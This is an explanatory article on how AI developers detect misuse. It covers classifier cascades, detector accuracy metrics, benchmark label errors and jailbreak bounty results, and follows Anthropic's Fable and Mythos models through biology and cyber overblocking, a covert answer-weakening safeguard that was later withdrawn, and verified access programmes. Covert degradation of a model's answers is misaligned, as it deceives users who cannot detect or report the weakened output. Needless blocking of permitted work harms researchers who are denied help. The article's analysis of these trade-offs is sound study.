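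Logging doesn't interrupt anyone, so it suits weak signals that wouldn't justify a block. It also lets reviewers look for attacks spread over many requests. But it can't prevent harm in the flagged exchange, and users give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it uses the data only for safety, doesn't train models on it, and records every time a person looks at it.

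Anthropic also considered giving worse answers, without telling the user, to requests that seemed aimed at frontier language-model development. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the outcry over this plan. Hiding the change denies attackers the feedback that a refusal gives them, but it is unfair to harmless users, who can't report a mistake they don't know about and may rely on a bad answer. Two days after launch, Anthropic changed the system card to describe an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

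### Changes since the launch of Fable 5

Anthropic has kept the two-stage design but changed what it blocks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, says the model may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that software companies distribute. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't, so the type of code submitted gives the detector some indirect evidence about who is asking.

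Under this policy, Fable 5.1 should help a user who pastes in the source code of a file-sharing program and asks it to find mistakes, but it should block a request to turn one of those mistakes into an exploit. Having the source code is imperfect evidence about the user, because many programs' code is public and attackers can download it too.

Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, but still expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic reported that an August update to Fable 5's biology rules had already cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

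Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two as one model with two levels of safeguards. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's expanded verification programmes.

OpenAI also combines detectors with restricted access. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch the model could help with defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits and planned to open more complex work to trusted users later. OpenAI says it also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and uses monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity. SecureBio's tests indicate that OpenAI kept separate biological classifiers on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

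OpenAI and Anthropic began with different first stages. OpenAI's fast classifiers detect a subject, such as biology, and the second tier assesses whether the content is dangerous. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ detects harmful exchanges from the start, which sends less traffic to the stage that uses more compute. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes an approach closer to OpenAI's, in which the probe escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. Screening by subject gives the first stage an easier task but uses more compute overall, because much of the escalated traffic is harmless.

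## How is a detector's accuracy measured?

Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, which is the share of all traffic that the system blocks. This rate doesn't measure what share of attacks the system catches or what share of its refusals are mistakes. The second share depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

Suppose a detector checks one million exchanges, ten of which are harmful. It flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones. On average, the results are:

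| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 500 | 999,490 | 999,990 |

The true positive rate, also called recall or the detection rate, is the share of harmful exchanges that the detector flags, which in this example is 9.5 / 10, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, here 500 / 999,990, or 0.05%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 9.5 / 509.5, or 1.9%. About 98% of the flags are false alarms, even though the detector classifies 99.95% of all exchanges correctly. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure when harmful exchanges are this rare, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% of exchanges correctly.

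Some researchers report the complements of the true and false positive rates. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), for example, uses the missed-attack rate (1 minus the true positive rate) and the benign pass rate (1 minus the false positive rate).

If *π* is the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful, then

precision = *π* · TPR / (*π* · TPR + (1 − *π*) · FPR)

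where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Catching all ten attacks would raise precision only to 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 16%. The base rate in this example is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. In the sample of prompts that OpenAI's moderation team studied, 0.04% involved self-harm. For a harm that common, the same detector would have a precision of 43%.

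Even at 1.9% precision, a flag raises the probability that an exchange is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 54. That justifies a second check or a fallback to a weaker model, but it would be a poor reason to close somebody's account.

### The trade-off curve

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. Alfano and colleagues tested their cyber-misuse probe on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. At a higher threshold, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%.

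Plotting the pair of rates for every possible threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A perfect detector's curve goes through the top left corner, and random guessing produces the diagonal. AUC is the area under this curve.

AUC can mislead because most of the curve covers thresholds that no public service could use. The probe had a higher AUC (0.962) than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.953), a general language model that judged the same requests. But at a false positive rate of about 2%, DeepSeek caught 74.8% of the harmful requests and the probe caught 67.6%. Alfano and colleagues therefore also report the area under the curve for false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. DeepSeek scored 0.893 on this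 measure and the probe scored 0.867. Even a 10% false positive rate is far too high for most services, since it would mean 100,000 false alarms in a million harmless exchanges.

### False alarms over a whole session

False alarms add up over a long conversation, as they do over the tokens of a long text. If each of *n* harmless exchanges has the same independent false positive rate *f*, the chance of at least one flag is

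1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, a harmless session of 100 exchanges has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. The chance rises to 39% for 1,000 exchanges, which a long-running agent might reach.

Exchanges in a real session are not independent, because someone who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another. In the extreme case, every exchange in a session gets the same verdict, and only 0.05% of harmless sessions contain a flag. The true figure should lie between 0.05% and 4.9%. The more the flags cluster, the fewer people they affect, but the more often each of those people is flagged.

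Because a single false flag can interrupt a whole session, Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of harmless sessions flagged, not the share of harmless exchanges. Two equally good detectors may have very different false-flag rates if one is measured per exchange and the other per session.

A detector has more chances to catch an attack that takes several exchanges. If its mistakes were independent, a detector that catches only 30% of harmful exchanges would have a 97% chance of flagging at least one exchange in an attack of ten. But a disguise that gets one exchange past the detector will probably work again, so the real probability could be much lower.

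### Why the refusal rate is not the false positive rate

A refusal rate such as the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++ mixes correct and mistaken refusals:

refusal rate = *π* · TPR + (1 − *π*) · FPR

If ten exchanges in a million are harmful, few refusals can be correct, so the refusal rate is almost the same as the false positive rate. If 200 in a million are harmful and the system catches 95% of them, 190 of its 500 refusals per million exchanges are correct, and the false positive rate is only 0.031%. A developer can't tell from the refusal rate which case applies, because nobody has labelled the traffic.

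The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many attacks a system misses. A system that refused one exchange in 2,000 at random would have the same 0.05% rate but would miss nearly every attack.

One solution is to have people label separate random samples of flagged and unflagged exchanges. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used this method to check a language model that searched AI agents' posts for details about the agents' owners. Reviewers confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts, a precision of 77.2%. They also found six real disclosures among 361 posts that the model hadn't flagged.

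A false negative rate is the share of real disclosures that the model missed. The paper reports it as 6 / 361, or 1.7%, but that figure is the share of unflagged posts that contained a disclosure. The two rates can differ greatly. If the model had flagged 1,000 posts out of 100,000, there would be 772 real disclosures among the flagged posts and about 1,650 among the rest, so the model would have missed 68% of all disclosures. The paper also uses "false positive rate" for the share of flagged posts that were mistakes, which is 1 minus precision. Such mix-ups are common enough that it's worth checking the denominator of a published rate.

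Sampling works well for measuring precision, but it finds few missed attacks because attacks are so rare. The detector in the opening example misses one attack in every two million exchanges, so a reviewer would have to read about two million unflagged exchanges to find one missed attack. Developers therefore estimate detection rates using attacks that people or models have written for testing.

### A low average can hide a high rate for specialists

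A detector can have a low overall false positive rate and still often wrongly flag one group of users. Suppose one exchange in a thousand comes from a biologist, and a detector wrongly flags 20% of the biologists' exchanges and 0.03% of everyone else's. Its overall false positive rate is 0.05%, but a biologist who asks ten independent questions has an 89% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

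Alfano and colleagues built a probe that flagged 0.09% of harmless coding sessions at one threshold and 0.56% at another. At the same thresholds, it flagged 2.0% and 5.7% of harmless cybersecurity requests. The difference is larger than it looks, because the probe has many chances to raise a false alarm in a session but only one in a single request.

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged more harmless scientific requests than their text classifiers did, although each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The paper doesn't break down the 0.05% refusal rate by profession, so the burden on scientists could be small or serious.

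The choice of harmless test prompts can make a detector look better than it is. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its detector, HERALD, wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average across seven equally weighted sets. HERALD made no mistakes on school maths problems and coding tasks, but it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of the everyday instructions in the Alpaca set, depending on the underlying model. None of the seven sets focuses on the questions that security researchers or toxicologists ask.

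A detector's accuracy can also vary by language. In a multilingual test, the smaller of the two models in *HaloGuard 1.0* had an average false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts it flagged) of 23.9%, but the rate for Indic languages was 68.5%.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many harmless examples, which are hard to collect for a small profession. In the test on coding sessions, one language model flagged none of the 3,217 harmless sessions. Alfano and colleagues calculate that its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. By the same method, showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 7,700 harmless sessions with no flags.

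### Disputed labels

A benchmark is a set of examples that people or models have already labelled, so researchers can calculate error rates directly. Those rates are only as accurate as the labels. Zaratiana and colleagues inspected a sample of GLiGuard's apparent errors on five benchmarks and found many labels they considered wrong or debatable. One prompt labelled safe asked for help finding a hit man, and another asked how much of something would be a fatal dose. A prompt labelled unsafe asked for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a character in *The Lord of the Rings*.

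Some labels made sense only with context that GLiGuard never received. Annotators labeled "Yes, that is the one" unsafe because they had judged the whole conversation it came from. Other labels depended on policy, such as whether a person's account of a cycling accident is unsafe content. GLiGuard also made real mistakes because it was sensitive to alarming words. For example, it flagged a question about charging for a newsletter as non-violent crime.

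The inspection shows what kinds of label are in dispute but not how common they are. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers reviewed 1,420 of their classifier's apparent errors and judged that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of cases, the classifier was wrong in 45.6%, and the rest were ambiguous. They judged the label wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

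That improvement is probably overstated. The developers judged their classifier's errors by their own rules, which had also shaped its training. They also reviewed only cases where the classifier and the benchmark disagreed. If both wrongly labeled a prompt safe, nobody reviewed it, so the corrections could only improve the score.

When people review disputed labels, they sometimes change them from safe to harmful about as often as the reverse. Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel difficult prompts, and 15.2% changed from safe to harmful while 12.3% changed from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among prompts written to disguise their purpose (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%).

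*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines 32,460 examples from nine datasets under 15 shared categories. Several language models relabel the examples, and people settle the disagreements. This should make the labels more consistent, but it may miss mistakes that all the models share, because people review only the examples on which the models disagree.

Label errors also limit how low a false positive rate a benchmark can confirm. Suppose 1% of the prompts labeled harmless are actually harmful. A perfect detector would flag them and appear to have a false positive rate of 1%, which is 20 times the 0.05% rate that Anthropic reports on live traffic.

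### What a benchmark score leaves out

Many benchmark results are F1 scores, which depend on the base rate because precision does. A detector that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 90% if half of the test prompts are harmful, but only 15% if 1% are. A score from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance on live traffic.

SimpleSafetyTests, one of the benchmarks used to evaluate GLiGuard and HaloGuard, contains only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged every text would get a perfect score.

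Detectors' rankings also change with the policy behind the labels. In the comparison by Zaratiana and colleagues, ShieldGemma scored higher than Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset (80.5 to 68.8) but lower on HarmBench (57.3 to 100).

Differences in policy also complicate the results of a study of misinformation. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) collected false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions and turned them into 440 requests for articles. They translated the requests into eight languages and swapped in the names of people and places from 195 countries, which produced 669,280 prompts. They then ran three generations of Llama Guard on all of them.

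The first two generations of Llama Guard flagged 4.2% and 6.1% of the English prompts, and the third flagged 42.6%. Khan and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to a new category for defamation. Many of the prompts still didn't fit any category. One asked for an article about a fall in full-time jobs under President Biden, which is misleading but doesn't defame anyone. Llama Guard may be applying its policy correctly when it passes such a prompt, so the share of prompts flagged depends on what the policy covers as well as how well the classifier applies it.

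Policy can't explain the differences between languages, because the prompts were translations of one another. The third Llama Guard flagged 50.3% of the prompts in Urdu but only 9.1% in Igbo. The low figure for Igbo is good evidence of a weakness, but the high figure for Urdu is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't run the classifiers on harmless prompts. They wrote 400 requests based on true claims, but used them to test a fact-checking system. Llama Guard may detect misinformation better in Urdu than in English, or it may just flag more of everything in Urdu, as HaloGuard does in Indic languages.

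### Matched controls

A test can separate these two explanations by including harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for chemistry in *ChemGuard-MS*, comparing requests about 13 high-risk compounds with matching requests about 13 control compounds, each presented in 16 ways. The table shows how often three guard models restricted the requests.

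| Guard model | High-risk compounds | Control compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 26.0% | 34.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Nemotron Content Safety | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The middle column is a true positive rate, and the right-hand column is a false positive rate. All three models are close to the diagonal of the ROC graph, where a detector does no better than guessing. With only 13 compounds in each group, the small differences may well be due to chance.

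In a further experiment, gpt-oss-safeguard received requests about 12 high-risk compounds and six "near-controls", presented in 90 ways. It restricted both groups alike under most families of prompts. In three versions with an academic framing, it blocked all 72 requests about high-risk compounds and all 36 about the near-controls. In a test with only high-risk compounds, this would have counted as perfect detection. These results apply to the policy instructions and formats tested, and a more detailed chemical policy might help the models tell the compounds apart.

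Shao and colleagues built their own system, which judges the compound and the user's intent separately. It assesses the compound using official registers, similarity to known dangerous compounds, and predicted effects. A small language model classifies what the user wants to do. The system allows requests to describe a compound or protect people from it. Requests to make, alter or obtain it can be blocked, allowed or held for human review.

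The system blocked 93.9% of requests to make, alter or obtain high-risk compounds and held the rest for review, so none went through automatically. It also blocked 4.1% of such requests about reference compounds and held another 21.0%. The error rate for these harmless requests is about 4% if only blocks count as errors and about 25% if delays count too.

The main test of the language model had 31,488 cases, made by combining 492 compounds with 64 request templates. All 269 requests for descriptions that the full system wrongly restricted came from two of those templates. The test therefore provides far less independent evidence about wording than 31,488 separately written requests would.

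The team also tested how well a simpler chemical screen, based on similarity and physical properties, would have detected new compounds as they came under legal control. At each date, the screen could use only compounds already on the register. It detected 57 of 58 new compounds whose core structure was already on the register, but only 33 of 49 with a new core structure. A test that mixed old and new compounds at random would have hidden much of this weakness.

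### What red-teaming measures

Benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, while a human red-teamer can study a detector's responses and try different attacks. Red-teaming therefore gives better evidence of how a detector handles determined attackers, but its results are harder to express as a rate.

A detector's measured failure rate can depend on whether researchers count attempts or harmful behaviours. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks with their probe in place, 0.56% of all attempts succeeded without a flag. But the attempts covered 88 harmful behaviours, and for 16 of those (18%), at least one successful attack went unflagged. The rate per behaviour matters more if an attacker can keep trying, because one success may be enough.

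Cunningham and colleagues mainly report high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which adjusts for some systems receiving more attempts than others. However, a participant who sends thousands of small variations on a failed idea makes the detector look stronger, because these add attempts without adding vulnerabilities. The team removed participants who triggered refusals on 5% of their queries or fewer, since they might have been using the free access for something else. A different cut-off would have changed all the rates.

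Hours measure effort more directly, but a beginner's hour counts the same as an expert's. The team estimated the total time from logs of activity in five-minute blocks, while participants reported how long they took to find particular jailbreaks.

The test conditions also differed between systems. For the later ones, the team replaced four of the eight target questions, let participants practise on the old questions with the grading criteria, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. The systems also protected different language models, although the researchers don't think this affected the comparison much.

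The final system is probably harder to break than the oldest one, but small counts add a lot of uncertainty. The final system had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. If every attempt were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the oldest system's rate of 0.019. If the two systems had been equally easy to break, the final one would still have had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities by chance about 15% of the time.

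Cunningham and colleagues also note that the final system had the longest minimum time to a first discovery, at 30 hours. This is weak evidence that it is stronger, because the minimum of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single discovery time even if the systems are equally strong.

The same caution applies to the finding that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. If testers like these found one every 580 hours on average, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in the 1,736 hours they spent. A team of ten working full time would put in 580 hours in about a week and a half. The result is good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard for those people to find with their tools and in that time, but not that none exists. For the earlier cascade, outside experts found universal jailbreaks that the bounty programme had missed.

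Real attackers don't usually get practice questions with grading criteria, and they may lose their accounts after repeated flags. But they can keep a successful method secret and go on using it, and some could spend far more than the programme's top reward of $35,000.

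## Why are harmless requests blocked, and what reduces it?

Detectors block harmless requests for two reasons. Sometimes the detector misclassifies a request, as when GLiGuard flagged a question about charging for a newsletter as crime. In other cases, the developer has chosen to block a group of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, to stop the few harmful ones among them.

A harmless request may be blocked because the classifier made a mistake, which better training can correct, or because the request falls within the developer's safety margin. That margin shrinks only if the developer learns to distinguish the harmless requests in it from the harmful ones, finds out more about who is asking, or accepts more risk. A blocked user can't tell which reason applies, because the notice looks the same in both cases.

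### Weighing a wrongful block against a missed attack

Suppose a detector gives a request a probability *p* of being harmful, and that these probabilities are accurate. Let *B* be the cost of blocking a harmless request and *M* the cost of answering a harmful one. The expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) · *B*, and the expected cost of answering is *p* · *M*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

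*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

If answering a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request that is more likely than not to be harmful. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to a 1/1,001 probability of harm, or about 0.1%.

If 10,000 requests each have a 0.2% probability of being harmful, on average 20 are harmful and 9,980 are harmless. The table shows three ways of handling them, with *B* set at 1 and *M* at 1,000.

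| Decision | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests answered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all | 0 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Block all | 9,980 | 0 | 9,980 |
| Use a better detector and block the riskier 1,000 | 981 | 1 | 1,981 |

With the original detector, blocking every request is the better choice for the developer, even though 499 out of every 500 are harmless. The better detector in the last row splits the same requests into a group of 1,000 with 19 harmful requests and a group of 9,000 with one. The probability of harm is 1.9% in the first group and about 0.011% in the second, so the developer can let the second group through. This reduces wrongful blocks by 90% without changing how the developer weighs the two mistakes.

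A more dangerous model can cancel this improvement. If *M* rises to 10,000, the threshold falls to just under 0.010%, and the developer should block the second group again. This helps explain why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with deliberately cautious safeguards, since the model could help attackers more than Anthropic's earlier public models could. A fallback also lowers the threshold, because it makes each wrongful block less harmful.

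The formula simplifies the real decision. Building a weapon takes many steps, so nobody can reliably estimate how much harm results from failing to block one harmful answer. A blocked attacker may also try again, in which case the block prevents less harm than the formula assumes. And much of the harm from a wrongful block may fall on people outside the company, such as patients waiting for a treatment, so a developer that counts only its own customers' frustration will block too much.

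### Blocking nearly all biology on Fable 5

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but by the time it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it was no longer sure this was enough. It said that well-resourced attackers might seek help with highly risky research, and that models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models in the same class as Fable 5 beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. That ability is useful for designing gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

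Anthropic therefore routed almost all biology requests to Claude Opus 4.8 when it launched Fable 5, though it expected many false positives. It said that refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people whose work had nothing to do with biology.

The blocks affected much more than weapons research. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a report of fallbacks in the coding tool Claude Code from Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. Users say these fallbacks can happen on their first message. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic,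 praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

These individual complaints don't show how often harmless users were blocked, and neither does Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, that figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption and not a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, so the rate for biologists could have been far higher.

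The rate was higher on some sets of demanding tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, which combines ten tests. The safeguards even interrupted tasks on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and Fable 5 received a zero for each interrupted task. It scored 17.1% overall, compared with 26.9% for the generally weaker Opus 5. Anthropic says the interruptions probably lowered Fable 5's scores but doesn't say by how much.

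A biologist whose requests were blocked could keep using Opus 4.8 if they had been using it before the launch, so the release took little away from them. But they didn't get the improvement that colleagues in other fields did, and an unexpected fallback could disrupt their work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some harmless sessions stopped in the middle of a task and that the overblocking became a running joke.

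### The biology update in August

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution. The team described harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and released it on 6 August.

Anthropic explains the change with a diagram that orders requests from clearly harmless, through a safety margin of very likely harmless requests, to dual-use and then clearly harmful ones. At launch, the classifier's boundary was so far towards the harmless end that it blocked nearly the whole margin. The update moved the boundary closer to the dual-use requests. Anthropic attributes this to the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, much like the better detector in the table above.

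In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users could now use Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and healthcare professionals could use it for more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

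The effect on total fallbacks depends on the share that biology caused. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks would reduce the total by 42.5% if biology caused half of all fallbacks, but by only 17% if it caused a fifth. A programmer who never asked about biology would notice no difference.

Anthropic's August figure was an 85% reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, including those of professional researchers, whose requests are still blocked. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, says instead that the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both figures can be right only if elementary questions had caused nearly all of the original fallbacks. In that case, the update would have helped most users but done very little for working biologists.

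Blocking a virologist's harmless request would ordinarily count as a false positive, but Anthropic's classifier is supposed to flag the request because the policy covers dual-use research. A better classifier would block it more reliably, so the virologist needs either a different policy or a way to show who they are.

A drop in fallbacks also doesn't show by itself that a classifier has improved, since a developer can always reduce fallbacks by missing more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. Detection rates from before and after the update would be stronger evidence.

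### Fewer cybersecurity blocks on Fable 5.1

Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity safeguards after the June suspension by adding a classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. It reports that Fable 5.1 reduced false positives by 60% in September. More precisely, it says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than on Fable 5.

Some interventions are correct, so not every intervention is a false positive. Part of the fall in interventions came from the policy change that lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code.

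Anthropic hasn't said how much of the reduction in interventions came from its policy change and how much came from the detector itself. Suppose interventions fell from 100 to 40, and 40 of the original 100 had stopped vulnerability searches that Anthropic now allows. The policy change would account for those 40. The other 60 would have fallen to 40, so the detector itself would be blocking a third less, not 60% less.

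The change may still have been worthwhile, because careful programmers routinely look for flaws in their own code. Fable 5.1 still redirects penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system).

Blocks also cost Anthropic business, which gives it a reason to reduce them. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions.

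### The safeguard that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping other developers build frontier language models. Unlike the biology and cybersecurity safeguards, it did not notify the user. The model still answered, but Anthropic made its answers less effective. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the safeguard in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

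Anthropic already had terms of service, but argued that enforcing the restriction through safeguards avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". It gave a different reason for hiding the safeguard in a later statement, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which Anthropic said let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

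If attackers can reword a request until it no longer triggers a notice, the developer may also have to block the likely rewordings, and many harmless requests will resemble them.

But a hidden safeguard also affects users whose answers it doesn't weaken. At 0.03%, about 300 requests in a million would get a weakened answer. If a visible safeguard had to be ten times as broad, it would send 3,000 requests in a million to Opus 4.8, but every one of those users would know. Under the hidden version, anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning had reason to wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it, and outsiders couldn't check the 0.03% estimate.

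Criticism began within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that research on cancer or Alzheimer's could suffer when it involved AI development.

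Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic could keep using its leading model for frontier research while holding back everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. According to Fortune (2026), he proposed instead that the leading laboratory should agree not to use its own best model for frontier AI work, while everyone else kept access.

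Anthropic ended the secrecy the day after launch. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using its API would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The restriction remained in place, and although Willison welcomed the notices, he would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

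Openness may have increased false positives less than Anthropic feared. By September, the company listed frontier language-model development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. Anthropic now says the category covers a narrow set of tasks, including infrastructure for training across many machines, AI chip design, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. It hasn't published the false positive rate before and after the change, so the size of the trade-off is still unknown.

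### Why the text of a request isn't enough

As in the file-sharing example, harmless and harmful users could word some biology requests identically. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug company or a poisoner could ask for help isolating those components. Live vaccine producers likewise have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

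To tell a drug researcher from an attacker, the developer needs evidence that is harder to fake than an explanation in the conversation, such as a confirmed identity and employer. An attacker can also claim to be a drug researcher, so asking users to explain themselves isn't enough.

This evidence changes the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose one in 10,000 people who use a model for security work wants to cause harm, and those people are 20 times as likely as the others to ask for an exploit. A request for an exploit then has about a 20 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, or 0.2%, so a developer with the 0.1% threshold from earlier should block it. If only one in a million verified users wants to cause harm, the same request from a verified user has about a 0.002% chance of being harmful, and the developer should answer it.

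That works only if attackers can't get into verified accounts. If they had stolen one account in 1,000, the probability would rise to about 2%, which is ten times the probability for an unverified user. Access programmes therefore need to set security requirements for the people they approve, as well as check who they are.

### Verified access programmes

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access to models with fewer blocks on security work. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants provide details for verifying their identity and organisation, describe their work, and confirm that they meet the security requirements. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days and places each applicant at the highest level they qualify for. The levels are:

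- Defense Access, which is open to organisations and to individuals with a paid plan.
- Red Team Access, which is only for organisations.
- Specialized Access, for which Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing, the company's earlier programme for defenders of critical software, move to this level.

An approved tester could, for example, check whether a vulnerability is exploitable, which the ordinary safeguards may interrupt. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to approved testers, and the company can narrow or withdraw their access. It normally keeps data from the programme to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Members with Defense Access must adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, by 15 December 2026. Until then, those keys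 expire every seven days.

Approval is also limited to an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A security company that wants its staff to use the model on a customer's systems needs separate approval. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that customers would operate themselves. Such products would let people Anthropic hasn't checked give instructions to a less restricted model.

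Biologists waited longer for a similar route. At the June launch, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers and companies could join an access programme in the coming weeks. By September, it had enrolled the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. They use Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while the safeguards for other fields stay on. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says life sciences researchers can now apply for advanced capabilities through the programme.

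OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber serves the same purpose for security work. It lets approved users do work that OpenAI's safeguards block for the public, such as large-scale automated searches for flaws. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for some researchers doing beneficial work.

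### Who gets left out

Verified access helps harmless users who can prove who they are, but many can't, and others are excluded even if they can. An independent researcher can't get Red Team Access from Anthropic, however skilled they are. OpenAI's biology programme requires an institution with a service agreement, which rules out individuals and probably many small laboratories. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations could use it, although attackers and defenders work worldwide.

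Anthropic may also turn down an organisation because of the laws where it operates, the risk that a government could force it to hand over access, or a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. These are reasonable concerns, but they apply to a whole organisation or country, so a hospital's security team could be refused for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Howard's objection about the imbalance of power also applies, since a private company, sometimes together with one government, decides who may use the strongest tools.

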